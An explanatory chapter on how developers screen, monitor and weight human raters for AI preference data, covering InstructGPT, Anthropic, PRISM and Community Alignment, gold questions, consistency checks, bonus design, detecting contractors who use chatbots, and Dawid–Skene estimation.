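*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a project with the same 90% threshold, which the researchers checked on at least a tenth of each batch. They did not ask for full agreement, partly because of the expense and partly because it could add their own biases to the data.

A paid trial takes longest but most closely resembles the real job. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people judged debates between language models about questions with known answers. New workers spent a paid week on 24 practice questions and saw the correct answer after each. In a second week, the researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with other raters, along with anyone whose written explanations were poor. The two measures ranked workers similarly, which is some evidence that low agreement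 reflected weak reasoning. This evidence would be weaker if the questions were matters of taste. Removing a fixed quarter of workers also excludes competent people whenever fewer than a quarter are bad.

### InstructGPT's team and Anthropic's crowd

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they selected raters. The contrast between their methods is still useful, although neither description covers how the companies recruit today.

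Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants for the InstructGPT labelling team four tests. Applicants marked texts that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7 with a target of 6. Finally, applicants listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers treated the targets as flexible and made the final choice subjectively.

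The team wanted raters who noticed harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. It said it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, so it used the question about cultural groups instead. It kept the pool to about 40 people because close communication is easier with a small group working full time. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree.

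Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They therefore read samples of the workers' writing, which was easier than assessing their labels, and looked mainly at the roughly 20 people who had contributed most. They also let workers use their own ideas of helpfulness and harm. Coyne therefore treats the Anthropic study as a case of evidence and InstructGPT as a case of extension. He adds that neither fits its category perfectly, because OpenAI asked about cultural groups to gain knowledge its designers lacked, and Anthropic discussed the work with its raters in a chat channel.

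Anthropic's workers later turned out to agree with its researchers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's target was 75%, although the two companies used different material. Reward models trained on the workers' labels still did better than plain language models on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that the researchers had written earlier. The labels were weakest on facts. The team had told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check claims, and the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Good writers may be good judges of conversation, but Anthropic's approach would be a poor way to find raters for the paracetamol question.

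### How agreement tests narrow a pool

Screening raters by how often they agree with the researchers favours people who think like the researchers, even when the researchers only want to find careful workers. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of whom share the researchers' tastes, and each takes a test of 50 comparisons. In 30 comparisons one answer is plainly better, and every applicant has an 85% chance of agreeing with the researchers on each. The other 20 depend on taste, and applicants who share the researchers' tastes agree with them on 80% of these, while the rest agree on 40%.

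With a pass mark of 75%, about 93% of the like-minded applicants pass, but only about 9% of the others do. Like-minded people make up half of the applicants but about 92% of the resulting pool, even though both groups are equally good at recognising a plainly better answer. A longer test would make this worse, because fewer of the others would pass by luck.

If the developer scores only the 30 clear comparisons, both halves pass at the same rate. The developer can find such comparisons by having people with different views label a trial set independently, then keeping the items on which nearly all of them agree. Pure extension doesn't require this restriction, because the developer is then looking partly for shared taste.

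It is hard to tell how much the screen narrowed OpenAI's pool. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the raters had similar preferences, but they had all passed the same screen, so the test provides no evidence about the people the screen excluded.

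The unscreened raters, whom OpenAI hired through the same vendors, are a better comparison. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the trained raters did. That suggests the two groups' tastes didn't differ greatly, but InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different tastes could agree on it. Comparing two good answers in different styles would have revealed more about the raters' tastes.

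### Quotas, random invitation and weights

When raters are supposed to represent a population, the developer has to control who takes part. The simplest method is to set quotas. The developer decides how many people it wants from each group, for example by age and gender, and stops accepting members of a group once it has enough. Quotas work with ordinary crowdwork platforms, but they control only the traits the developer has chosen, and people within each group still choose whether to take part.

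Random invitation means drawing names by lot from a list that covers the population, such as a register of addresses. Everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited, so the method doesn't depend on the developer thinking of every trait that matters. It also fits Coyne's account of authority best. Its weakness is that people can refuse, and if only 5% of those invited accept, the participants have largely selected themselves. It is also slower and more expensive than advertising on a platform that already has thousands of workers.

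Post-stratification corrects an unbalanced sample after collection. The developer gives each rater the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare the same two answers, A and B, and people over 65 are 10% of the raters but 30% of the population. Each rater over 65 gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and everyone else gets 70/90, or about 0.78. If 67% of the older raters and 45% of the others prefer A, the result for A is 47% without the weights and 52% with them, so the preferred answer changes from B to A.

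The correction makes the result less precise. It reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 690, by the formula used earlier for the trained pool. In a small pool, the weighted result also depends heavily on a few people. Among 40 raters, only four would be over 65, and each would have 7.5% of the total weight. A careless error by one of them would count almost four times as much as the same error by a younger rater.

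When raters contribute different amounts, the developer should use shares of labels instead of shares of people. If the older raters work more slowly and supply only 5% of the labels, each of their labels needs a weight of 6.

As traits are added, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of raters. Four age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups, three levels of education and four regions make 480 combinations, so a sample of 300 leaves at least 180 of them empty. Survey statisticians usually match the total for each trait separately instead, a method called raking. This gives the right shares of older people and of graduates, but doesn't guarantee the right share of older graduates.

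Matching the population isn't always the right aim. When raters give evidence about harm, they may notice things that outsiders miss, and Coyne argues that a wide range of people then matters more than correct proportions. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply only ten of 1,000 raters in a proportional sample, so a developer who wants to learn what harms that group would do better to recruit 200 of its members. Ouyang and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to a minority's preferences when a text affects that minority in particular.

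### PRISM and the effect of choosing different raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used quotas on a larger scale than earlier preference collections. Through the crowdwork platform Prolific, they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The United Kingdom and United States samples had about 300 people each and were matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific could not supply such samples elsewhere, so the team ran 33 separate national studies, set quotas to give each region similar numbers, and balanced the genders where it could.

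Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with their favourite. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, and they linked every rating to the participant's anonymous profile. *PRISM-X* (2026) still used the dataset for experiments on personalised training, because few other datasets record both who the raters are and what they prefer.

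Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. So when raters write their own prompts, a developer who chooses the raters also partly chooses the prompts. Raters also had different preferences when they discussed the same subject. Fourteen people, half of them religious, asked in effect whether God exists, and they disagreed about which answers were better.

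The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation could be chance, since random samples of 100 people produced quite different orders among the top ten models.

In another experiment, the researchers had different samples of raters choose one model for everyone, then measured how well it suited different parts of the population. Samples of 10 or 20 chose poor models more often than samples of 100 did. When only men chose, women and non-binary people were worse off. A sample of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the American population better on average than a representative sample of 100 did, but those models suited non-white people less well. Developers need to look at results for each group, because a high average can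 hide a loss for a minority. No choice of raters would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model among Americans was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations where it competed with up to three others.

Even with quotas, the sample contained too many white, Western and educated people. The two national samples also differed somewhat from the census, and the team only partly corrected these differences.

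### Community Alignment and the answers on offer

Community Alignment, which Meta researchers published in 2025, is larger and relies less on English. The table compares it with PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 dataset, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
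| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Within the full dataset, the Meta team built subsets for all five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 raters in total. The subsets are not matched on education or region, and the team avoids calling them representative. When ten or more people judge the same prompt, researchers can separate differences in taste from differences in what people ask about. This is difficult with PRISM's free conversations.

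The team's main finding was that the answers raters see tend to reflect a narrower range of values than people hold. It commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the same countries, in samples that did match the population on education and region. For each everyday question, participants chose between answers selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or a secular outlook. People within each country differed widely. The team then asked 21 language models the same questions in English. The models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants. In most cases, four ordinary answers from one model included none that reflected traditional values.

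This limits what any group of raters can contribute. A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith cannot show that preference if all four answers are secular. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers used PRISM's prompts and answers, had GPT-4o always choose the answer closest to a given set of values, and trained models on its choices. The models hardly changed. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

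*PLURAL* (2026), a more recent dataset paper, cites this work when it says that PRISM lacks diversity of values, and adds that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries. The Western skew is a problem with the raters, but the lack of diverse values is better understood as a problem with the answers they rated, because the Meta experiment didn't use the raters' choices. A developer who replaced PRISM's participants with a perfect sample of humanity, but kept the same answers, would still have that problem.

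### What demographic weights cannot repair

Weighting relies on the raters from a group resembling the rest of that group, but people who sign up for online work often don't. In the earlier example, suppose that 80% of the raters over 65 use chatbots every day, compared with 20% of all people that age. Daily users prefer answer A 75% of the time, and the rest prefer it 35% of the time. The older raters then favour A 67% of the time, as before, but the true figure for all people over 65 is 43%.

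If the younger raters are typical of younger people, the correct result for the whole population is 44%. Weighting made the estimate worse, moving it from 47% to 52%, because it tripled the influence of people who resembled their group in age but not in their experience of chatbots. A developer who knows how common daily use is in the population can include it in the weights, but can't include traits that nobody has measured, such as patience with long answers or a willingness to discuss religion with a machine.

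Weighting also can't supply the views of people missing from the data. PRISM, for example, has no participants who don't speak English. Demographic weights don't make careless labels more accurate either, because personal traits barely predict how inconsistent a rater is, a finding covered in the next section.

Screening can also unbalance a sample that quotas have balanced. Suppose a group makes up the correct 30% of recruits, but half of its members fail a qualification test that only a fifth of the others fail. The group then makes up about 21% of the remaining raters. Reweighting can restore the group's share, but the members who passed may differ from those who failed, especially if the test measured fluency in English or agreement with the researchers. A test that checks only whether people read the answers and understood the task is safer for a representative sample. The developer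 should also record who fails, because a large difference between groups may mean that the test is measuring something else.

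## Checking labels while the work is under way

A screening test measures how well a rater worked on the day they took it. A few hundred comparisons later, the rater may be tired, in a hurry or letting a chatbot choose, so developers also check labels as they come in. They can compare a label with a known answer, with other people's labels or with the rater's earlier label for the same comparison, or look at how the rater worked.

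| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold question: a comparison with an agreed answer | Random clicking, misunderstood instructions, missing knowledge | Poor judgement on harder items; raters who recognise the questions |
| Attention check: an instruction such as "choose answer B here" | Raters who read nothing | Raters who read but judge carelessly |
| Overlapping assignment: several raters judge the same pair | Raters out of line with everyone else | Mistakes that most raters share |
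| Repeated item | Random clicking, unstable opinions | Fixed habits, such as always choosing the longer answer |
| Reworded item | Reactions to wording instead of content | Misunderstandings that a rater applies every time |
| Swapped answer order | A habit of choosing the first or second answer | Habits unrelated to position |
| Time log | Labels given faster than anyone could read | Raters who leave the page open and then guess |
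| Expert review | Factual errors and bad reasons | The expert's own mistakes and tastes |

### How many gold questions a rater needs

Suppose a developer wants to keep raters who pick the better answer 80% of the time and drop those who manage only 65%. Luck blurs the difference, since good raters have bad runs and poor raters have good ones. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the better rater and a 10% chance of keeping the worse one, the usual approximation for the number of questions is

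n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 1.282 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 72

The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that cut off the top 5% and 10% of a normal curve. The pass mark is 52 correct answers out of 72. Because scores are whole numbers, the actual risks at that mark are about 4% and 12%.

For a trained rater who gives 1,000 labels, as in the earlier example, 72 gold questions add about 7% to the work. The volunteers in that example give only 20 labels each. Even if all 20 were gold questions, the pass mark could be no higher than 13 without a 5% or greater risk of rejecting a better rater, and 60% of the worse raters would reach it. Giving each of the 10,000 volunteers 72 gold questions would require 720,000 test answers to collect 200,000 useful labels. Telling someone who clicks at random from an 80% rater is easier, but still takes about 19 gold questions.

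The developer therefore cannot judge an individual volunteer who gives only 20 labels, but can judge volunteers as a group. Giving each volunteer two gold questions would produce 20,000 results, enough to measure the crowd's average accuracy to within about one percentage point. The developer could also compare volunteers from different websites and stop recruiting from a site whose volunteers label poorly. The statistical models in the next section combine a few gold results with other evidence about each rater.

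These error rates apply to a single decision after all 72 questions. If the developer checks the score after every question and dismisses a rater as soon as their score falls below the mark, the developer will lose many more good raters, because most people's scores dip at some point.

### What makes a good gold question

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a mathematical model of raters and their employer to derive two requirements for test questions. The correct answer should be almost certain, and the question should have the same format as the rest of the work, because raters who can recognize the tests can save their effort for them.

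One of their descriptions of carelessness shows why certainty matters. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by the rater's effort, which runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. When the gap between two answers is 1, a fully careful rater picks the better one 73% of the time and a half-careful rater 62%. When the gap is 4, the figures are 98% and 88%. The raters differ by about 10 points in both cases, but luck affects their accuracy less at the larger gap, so the developer needs about 40 questions to tell them apart instead of 155. A question can also be too easy. At a gap of 10, the half-careful rater is right 99% of the time and looks almost as good as the careful one.

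Liu and colleagues tested paid raters on the crowdwork platform Prolific and found that gold questions taken from preference data revealed raters' behaviour better than attention checks did. An attention check, such as an instruction to choose answer B, tests only whether someone is reading. The team saved work by using a reward model to find suitable gold questions, but a developer who does the same should have people confirm the answers. Otherwise the test may favour raters who share the reward model's biases.

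Gold questions are least useful for checking the comparisons where developers most need human judgment. A rater may know which answer gives the right boiling point for water and still be careless in judging which condolence message is kinder. For the reasons given in the discussion of screening tests, developers can't fill this gap by treating their own taste as the correct answer, unless they want raters who share it.

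### Comparing raters with others and with themselves

Overlapping assignments need no agreed answers, but each item reveals less about a rater's accuracy. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 68% of pairs, while a 65% rater and an 80% rater agree on 59%. A 15-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a 9-point difference in agreement, and detecting it with the same error rates takes about 240 shared items instead of 72 gold questions. However, the developer can use the extra labels for training, whereas answers to gold questions add nothing new.

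Overlap also penalises people with unusual but considered preferences. Before acting on low agreement, a developer should check whether the rater disagrees with others everywhere or only on matters of taste. Someone who agrees with the majority on clear comparisons but not on religious questions is probably not careless.

Repeating items avoids this problem because it compares each rater only with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, advise repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just remember their first choice. In their example, a repeat rate of 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to expose someone who clicks at random. At a rate of 5%, however, a rater reaches 15 repeats only after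 300 labels.

A rater who always clicks the first answer will look perfectly consistent if repeated comparisons keep the answers in the same order. If the order is swapped, the same rater will contradict every earlier choice. Developers can also shuffle the positions and count how often each person picks the first answer. With only 20 labels per person, this count can mislead, because about 118 of 10,000 volunteers with no position preference would pick the same position at least 16 times by chance.

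Rewording a question tests whether raters respond to its content or its phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but reject a pair in which one version asks whether a response is accurate and the other whether it is accurate and complete. If different raters see each version, the check needs no extra labels, but a difference in their answers may then come from the raters instead of the wording. They estimate that 1,000 pairs take two to four hours of skilled work. That is at most about 14 seconds per pair, which seems far too little for careful writing.

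Logging the time spent on each label takes very little effort. At 250 words a minute, reading a prompt and two answers of 300 words each takes over two minutes, so a rater who submits a label after ten seconds can't have read everything. The label may still be reasonable if one answer is plainly broken from the first line. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast work and avoiding pay rules that penalize raters for taking their time.

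### Expert review and self-consistency

When an expert checks a sample of someone's labels, the expert's own preferences interfere with the assessment. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how much this matters and compare expert review with self-consistency. Several of them also wrote the paper on gold questions.

Their model divides a rater's labels into careful and careless ones. A careless label is a coin toss. A careful label follows the preferences of the wider population, so if 75% of people prefer answer A, a careful rater chooses A with a probability of 75%. The developer wants to know the share of labels that are careful, which the paper calls η (eta). The chance that a label agrees with the expert's is

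agreement with the expert = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how clear the comparisons are to both people. For a single pair, c is 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater chooses A and q is the chance that the expert does. The model uses the average over all pairs.

If both chances are 75%, c is 0.25. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 62.5% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 60%. Telling these two raters apart with the error rates used above would take about 3,200 expert judgements. If both chances are 95%, c rises to 0.81 and about 140 judgements are enough.

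Liu and colleagues also calculated the smallest error that any expert test could achieve on four preference datasets, even if the expert knew what share of people preferred each answer. On three, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear. A weekly check on a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week could mean inspecting a few hundred. They remark that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling.

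Under self-consistency monitoring, raters judge some pairs twice and the developer counts how often the two labels match:

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

Here δ (delta) is the share of careful judgements on which the rater is in effect guessing the second time. If δ is 0.1, the fully careful rater matches their own label 95% of the time, and the rater who is careful 80% of the time does so 86% of the time. About 80 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two raters apart, and no expert has to look at them. Checking self-consistency takes fewer inspected labels than checking agreement with an expert whenever 1 − δ is greater than c. Its advantage is therefore largest on subjective comparisons, as long as raters have settled views about them.

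The argument depends largely on that proviso. The figure of 75% for answer A could mean that three-quarters of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone wavers and picks A three times out of four. If everyone wavers, a fully careful rater matches their own earlier label only 62.5% of the time, exactly as often as they would match the expert, so repeating items has no advantage. Liu and colleagues think δ should be small for careful people and compare the methods at several values of it, but how stable people's judgements are is an empirical question.

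### One person, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that many judgements are not stable. They argue that developers should find out whether a rater has a preference at all before deciding how to combine raters' preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. People also form opinions on the spot, influenced by whatever the question brings to mind.

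The paper looks for both effects in PRISM's slider ratings and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

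The PRISM inconsistency rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts. At the same similarity threshold, an appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. More importantly, similar prompts can receive different answers, which people may fairly score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same prompt and answer, and only 44 of those also came from the same model.

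Those 44 cases are the strongest evidence from PRISM. The scores in them differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this case and 24 others as non-attitudes, which are ratings with no preference behind them. In 14 cases they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone who gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

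This sorting is the researchers' interpretation. PRISM participants also rated the first answers in a conversation next to those of other models, so a greeting could get a lower score because a better one appeared beside it. A rater whose use of the slider changes over time may still rank the same two answers in the same order. So the PRISM results don't show how often people would reverse a choice between two answers, and the researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

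PluriHarms made it possible to test how wording affects ratings. For three pairs of prompts judged equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, but by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. In four more pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other, and raters scored the worse one lower by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. These percentages could be quite different on other material, because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse.

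### What happens when inconsistent raters leave

To analyze filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater for inconsistency and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although the paper's summary describes the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering.

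The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts and panels of inconsistent raters on 11, but the paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Even without filtering, some verdicts on borderline prompts would change with a different set of five raters.

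A larger problem is that the score measures inconsistency across different prompts rather than repeated ones. It compares the spread of a person's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who gives 20 to a mild prompt and 95 to a dangerous one on the same theme has a large spread, even if both ratings are carefully considered, while someone who gives 90 to everything on the theme has almost none. The measure may therefore partly favour people who treat whole themes as harmful, which would help to explain why "consistent" raters gave higher ratings. A developer who filters raters this way could make a model stricter without making the data more accurate.

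The study also looked for traits that would let developers screen out inconsistent people in advance. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency. The scores formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad raters. Scores varied more than four times as much between themes as between people, which suggests that a developer would often do better to rewrite or drop a confusing kind of question than to dismiss the raters who struggle with it. Ghafouri and colleagues also propose an "unsure" button and separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

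Some researchers would reply that better statistics can correct for these problems. A reward model could include parameters for each rater's reliability and leniency and for each item's difficulty, so that unstable labels count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but object that they blur the difference between labels with no preference behind them and labels that depend on wording, which need different treatment. They add that standard noise models deal poorly with errors that lean in one direction. The reply is more convincing for leniency, since a model can estimate and correct a tendency to give low harm ratings, than for missing preferences, since a single label looks the same whether or not the rater had a preference. Either way, a developer needs repeated or reworded items to tell the difference.

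Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting by these scores produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question. They also point out that checking consistency won't reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

### Bonuses for checked work

Checks also influence how people work if their pay depends on the results. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model a company that sets a pay rule and a rater who then weighs the expected pay against the effort when deciding how much care to take. The rater dislikes uncertainty, so the company has to pay more on average when luck affects the outcome. They measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe care directly.

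An all-or-nothing bonus pays a fixed sum to anyone who passes, for example by giving matching labels on 70 of 80 repeated pairs. A linear bonus pays a small amount for each match. If n is the number of checked items, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best all-or-nothing bonus and to 1/n under a linear one. Going from 100 to 400 checked items therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of its original size under the all-or-nothing bonus and to 25% under the linear one. The researchers also prove that no pay rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. These results apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't show which bonus is better when only 20 of a rater's items are checked.

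The all-or-nothing bonus does worse because it motivates people mainly when they are near the pass mark. Raters safely above it gain little from extra care, and an unlucky run can cost a good rater the whole bonus. A linear bonus rewards each improvement equally, and one unlucky item reduces it only slightly.

The result changes if raters don't mind risk, because only average pay then matters to them. A suitable linear bonus then gives the company the ideal outcome however few items it checks. This may be nearly true of people who rate answers for pocket money, but probably not of those who need the income for rent. Earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed that all-or-nothing bonuses also do much better if people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, but Liu and colleagues consider continuous effort more realistic for labelling.

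All of this comes from proofs and simulations. The model also treats careless labels as random, while real raters can save effort by following a rule. If a company pays for self-consistency, a rater who always picks the longer answer earns the full bonus without judging quality. Basing part of the bonus on gold questions where the shorter answer is better would make that strategy less profitable.

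### Raters who let an AI choose

A rater can also save effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better. This is harder to catch than random clicking, because a good model will get most gold questions right, follow the instruction in an attention check and usually make the same choice when an item is repeated. The rater may score higher on these checks than an honest colleague, and would then earn a larger bonus.

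In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, Cox (2026) reported that contractors who worked on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, including one stating that projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor admitted using AI and showed him what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that had hired two of the contractors, told him that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes people once it confirms that they have used one.

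The article gives no rate of AI use. One contractor said that managers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which suggests more than a few isolated cases. The dismissals include only the people whom reviewers caught.

The instructions for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, forbid GPTZero and every other AI detection tool because "they are not reliable." Reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue, and must not tell the contractors what made them suspicious. According to Cox, the signs they look for include repeated words, very quick work, and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes.

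Most of these signs appear only in writing, and a preference label is just a click. Developers can ask for a short written reason with some labels so that reviewers have text to examine, but careful people may also write in a style that looks artificial. Contractors told Cox that colleagues post examples in chat channels and ask whether they are AI, and one said the answer is usually yes. Nobody in the article checked whether those answers were correct.

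Even a fairly good detector of AI use would flag many honest raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 AI users and 45 honest raters, so a third of those flagged are honest. A flag is a reason to look at more of a rater's work or ask how they made their choices, but it is too weak to justify dismissal by itself.

Undetected AI use reduces the variety of the labels more than their apparent quality. If 2,000 of the 10,000 volunteers in the earlier example copy the same model's verdicts, they act as one rater with a fifth of the crowd's weight. By the formula used before, the crowd's effective number of raters falls from 10,000 to about 25. Overlapping assignments hide the problem, because the 2,000 agree with one another and make the honest volunteers look like outliers. A developer could look for copying by running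 popular models on contested pairs and checking which raters match one of them unusually often. Some people's own preferences will happen to match a model's verdicts, and with 20 labels each, the evidence against any one volunteer would again be weak.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who worked on models for several companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Gold questions expose both habits if the contractor can't tell which questions they are. Random choices score about 50% and deliberate sabotage scores far below that, so a developer should treat a score close to zero as a sign of intent rather than carelessness.

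## Estimating each rater's reliability and weighting by it

Quality checks usually end with the developer keeping or dismissing a rater. The developer can also keep everyone and give more weight to the raters who are right more often. If the developer knows each rater's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the best weights.

### Weights for raters of known accuracy

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and raters make independent mistakes. A vote for A from a rater who is right 80% of the time makes the odds in favour of A 80 to 20, or 4. A vote for A from a 65% rater multiplies the odds by 65/35, about 1.86, and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds, so the developer can give each rater a fixed weight and choose the answer with the larger total. For a rater with accuracy p, the weight is the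 logarithm of the odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The 80% rater gets a weight of 1.39 and the 65% rater 0.62, so the better rater counts about 2.2 times as much. Someone who clicks at random gets 0. A rater who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

If the 80% rater picks A and two 65% raters pick B, the odds for A are 4 / 1.86², or about 1.16, so A has a 54% chance of being better even though the majority chose B. A third 65% rater picking B would reverse the result.

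Log-odds weights solve the dilution problem described earlier, in which five volunteers joined a trained rater who is right 83% of the time. When every vote counted equally, volunteers who were right 60% of the time lowered the verdict's accuracy to about 75%. With log-odds weights, they overrule the trained rater only when all five disagree with the rater, and accuracy is about 83.5%. If the volunteers are right 70% of the time, the weights raise accuracy from about 87% to 89%. When accuracies are known and errors are independent, adding raters can't make the weighted verdict less accurate on average. The formula fails when errors aren't independent, as when many volunteers copy the same chatbot.

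### Estimating accuracy from the labels alone

Gold questions can measure accuracy, but most volunteers answer too few of them. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no known answers. It starts with a rough guess at which answers are better and estimates each rater's accuracy by how often their labels match that guess. It then weights the raters' votes by those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation, or EM.

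Take three raters and four comparisons:

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 4 | B | A | B |

The first guess uses vote shares, so A has a probability of 100% in comparison 1 and B has 67% in comparison 2. A rater's accuracy is the average probability of the answers they chose. For Rater 1 that is (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67) / 4, or 75%. Rater 2 gets 67% and Rater 3 gets 58%.

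The next step recalculates the probabilities with these accuracies. In comparison 4, Raters 1 and 3 chose B, and their odds of being right are 3 and 1.4. Rater 2 chose A, with odds of 2. The odds for B are 3 × 1.4 / 2 = 2.1, a probability of 68%. The new probabilities give new accuracies, and the two steps repeat.

| Round | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Probability of B in comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
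| 1 | 75% | 67% | 58% | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% | 49% | 61% |
| 3 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 51% |
| 4 | 84% | 84% | 38% | 38% |
| Limit | 75% | 100% | 25% | 0% |

The method ends by overruling the majority in comparison 4 and treating Rater 2 as infallible. Rater 3 contradicted both colleagues in comparisons 2 and 3, so Rater 3's estimated accuracy fell below 50%, and their vote for B then counted in favour of A. Four comparisons are far too few to justify these conclusions.

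The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about raters that a few labels can't easily overturn. If the developer treats each rater as having already given five labels, four of them correct, the accuracies settle at about 83%, 78% and 65%, and B keeps a probability of 72% in comparison 4. Large collections need a prior too, because a dataset with millions of labels may still have only 20 from each volunteer.

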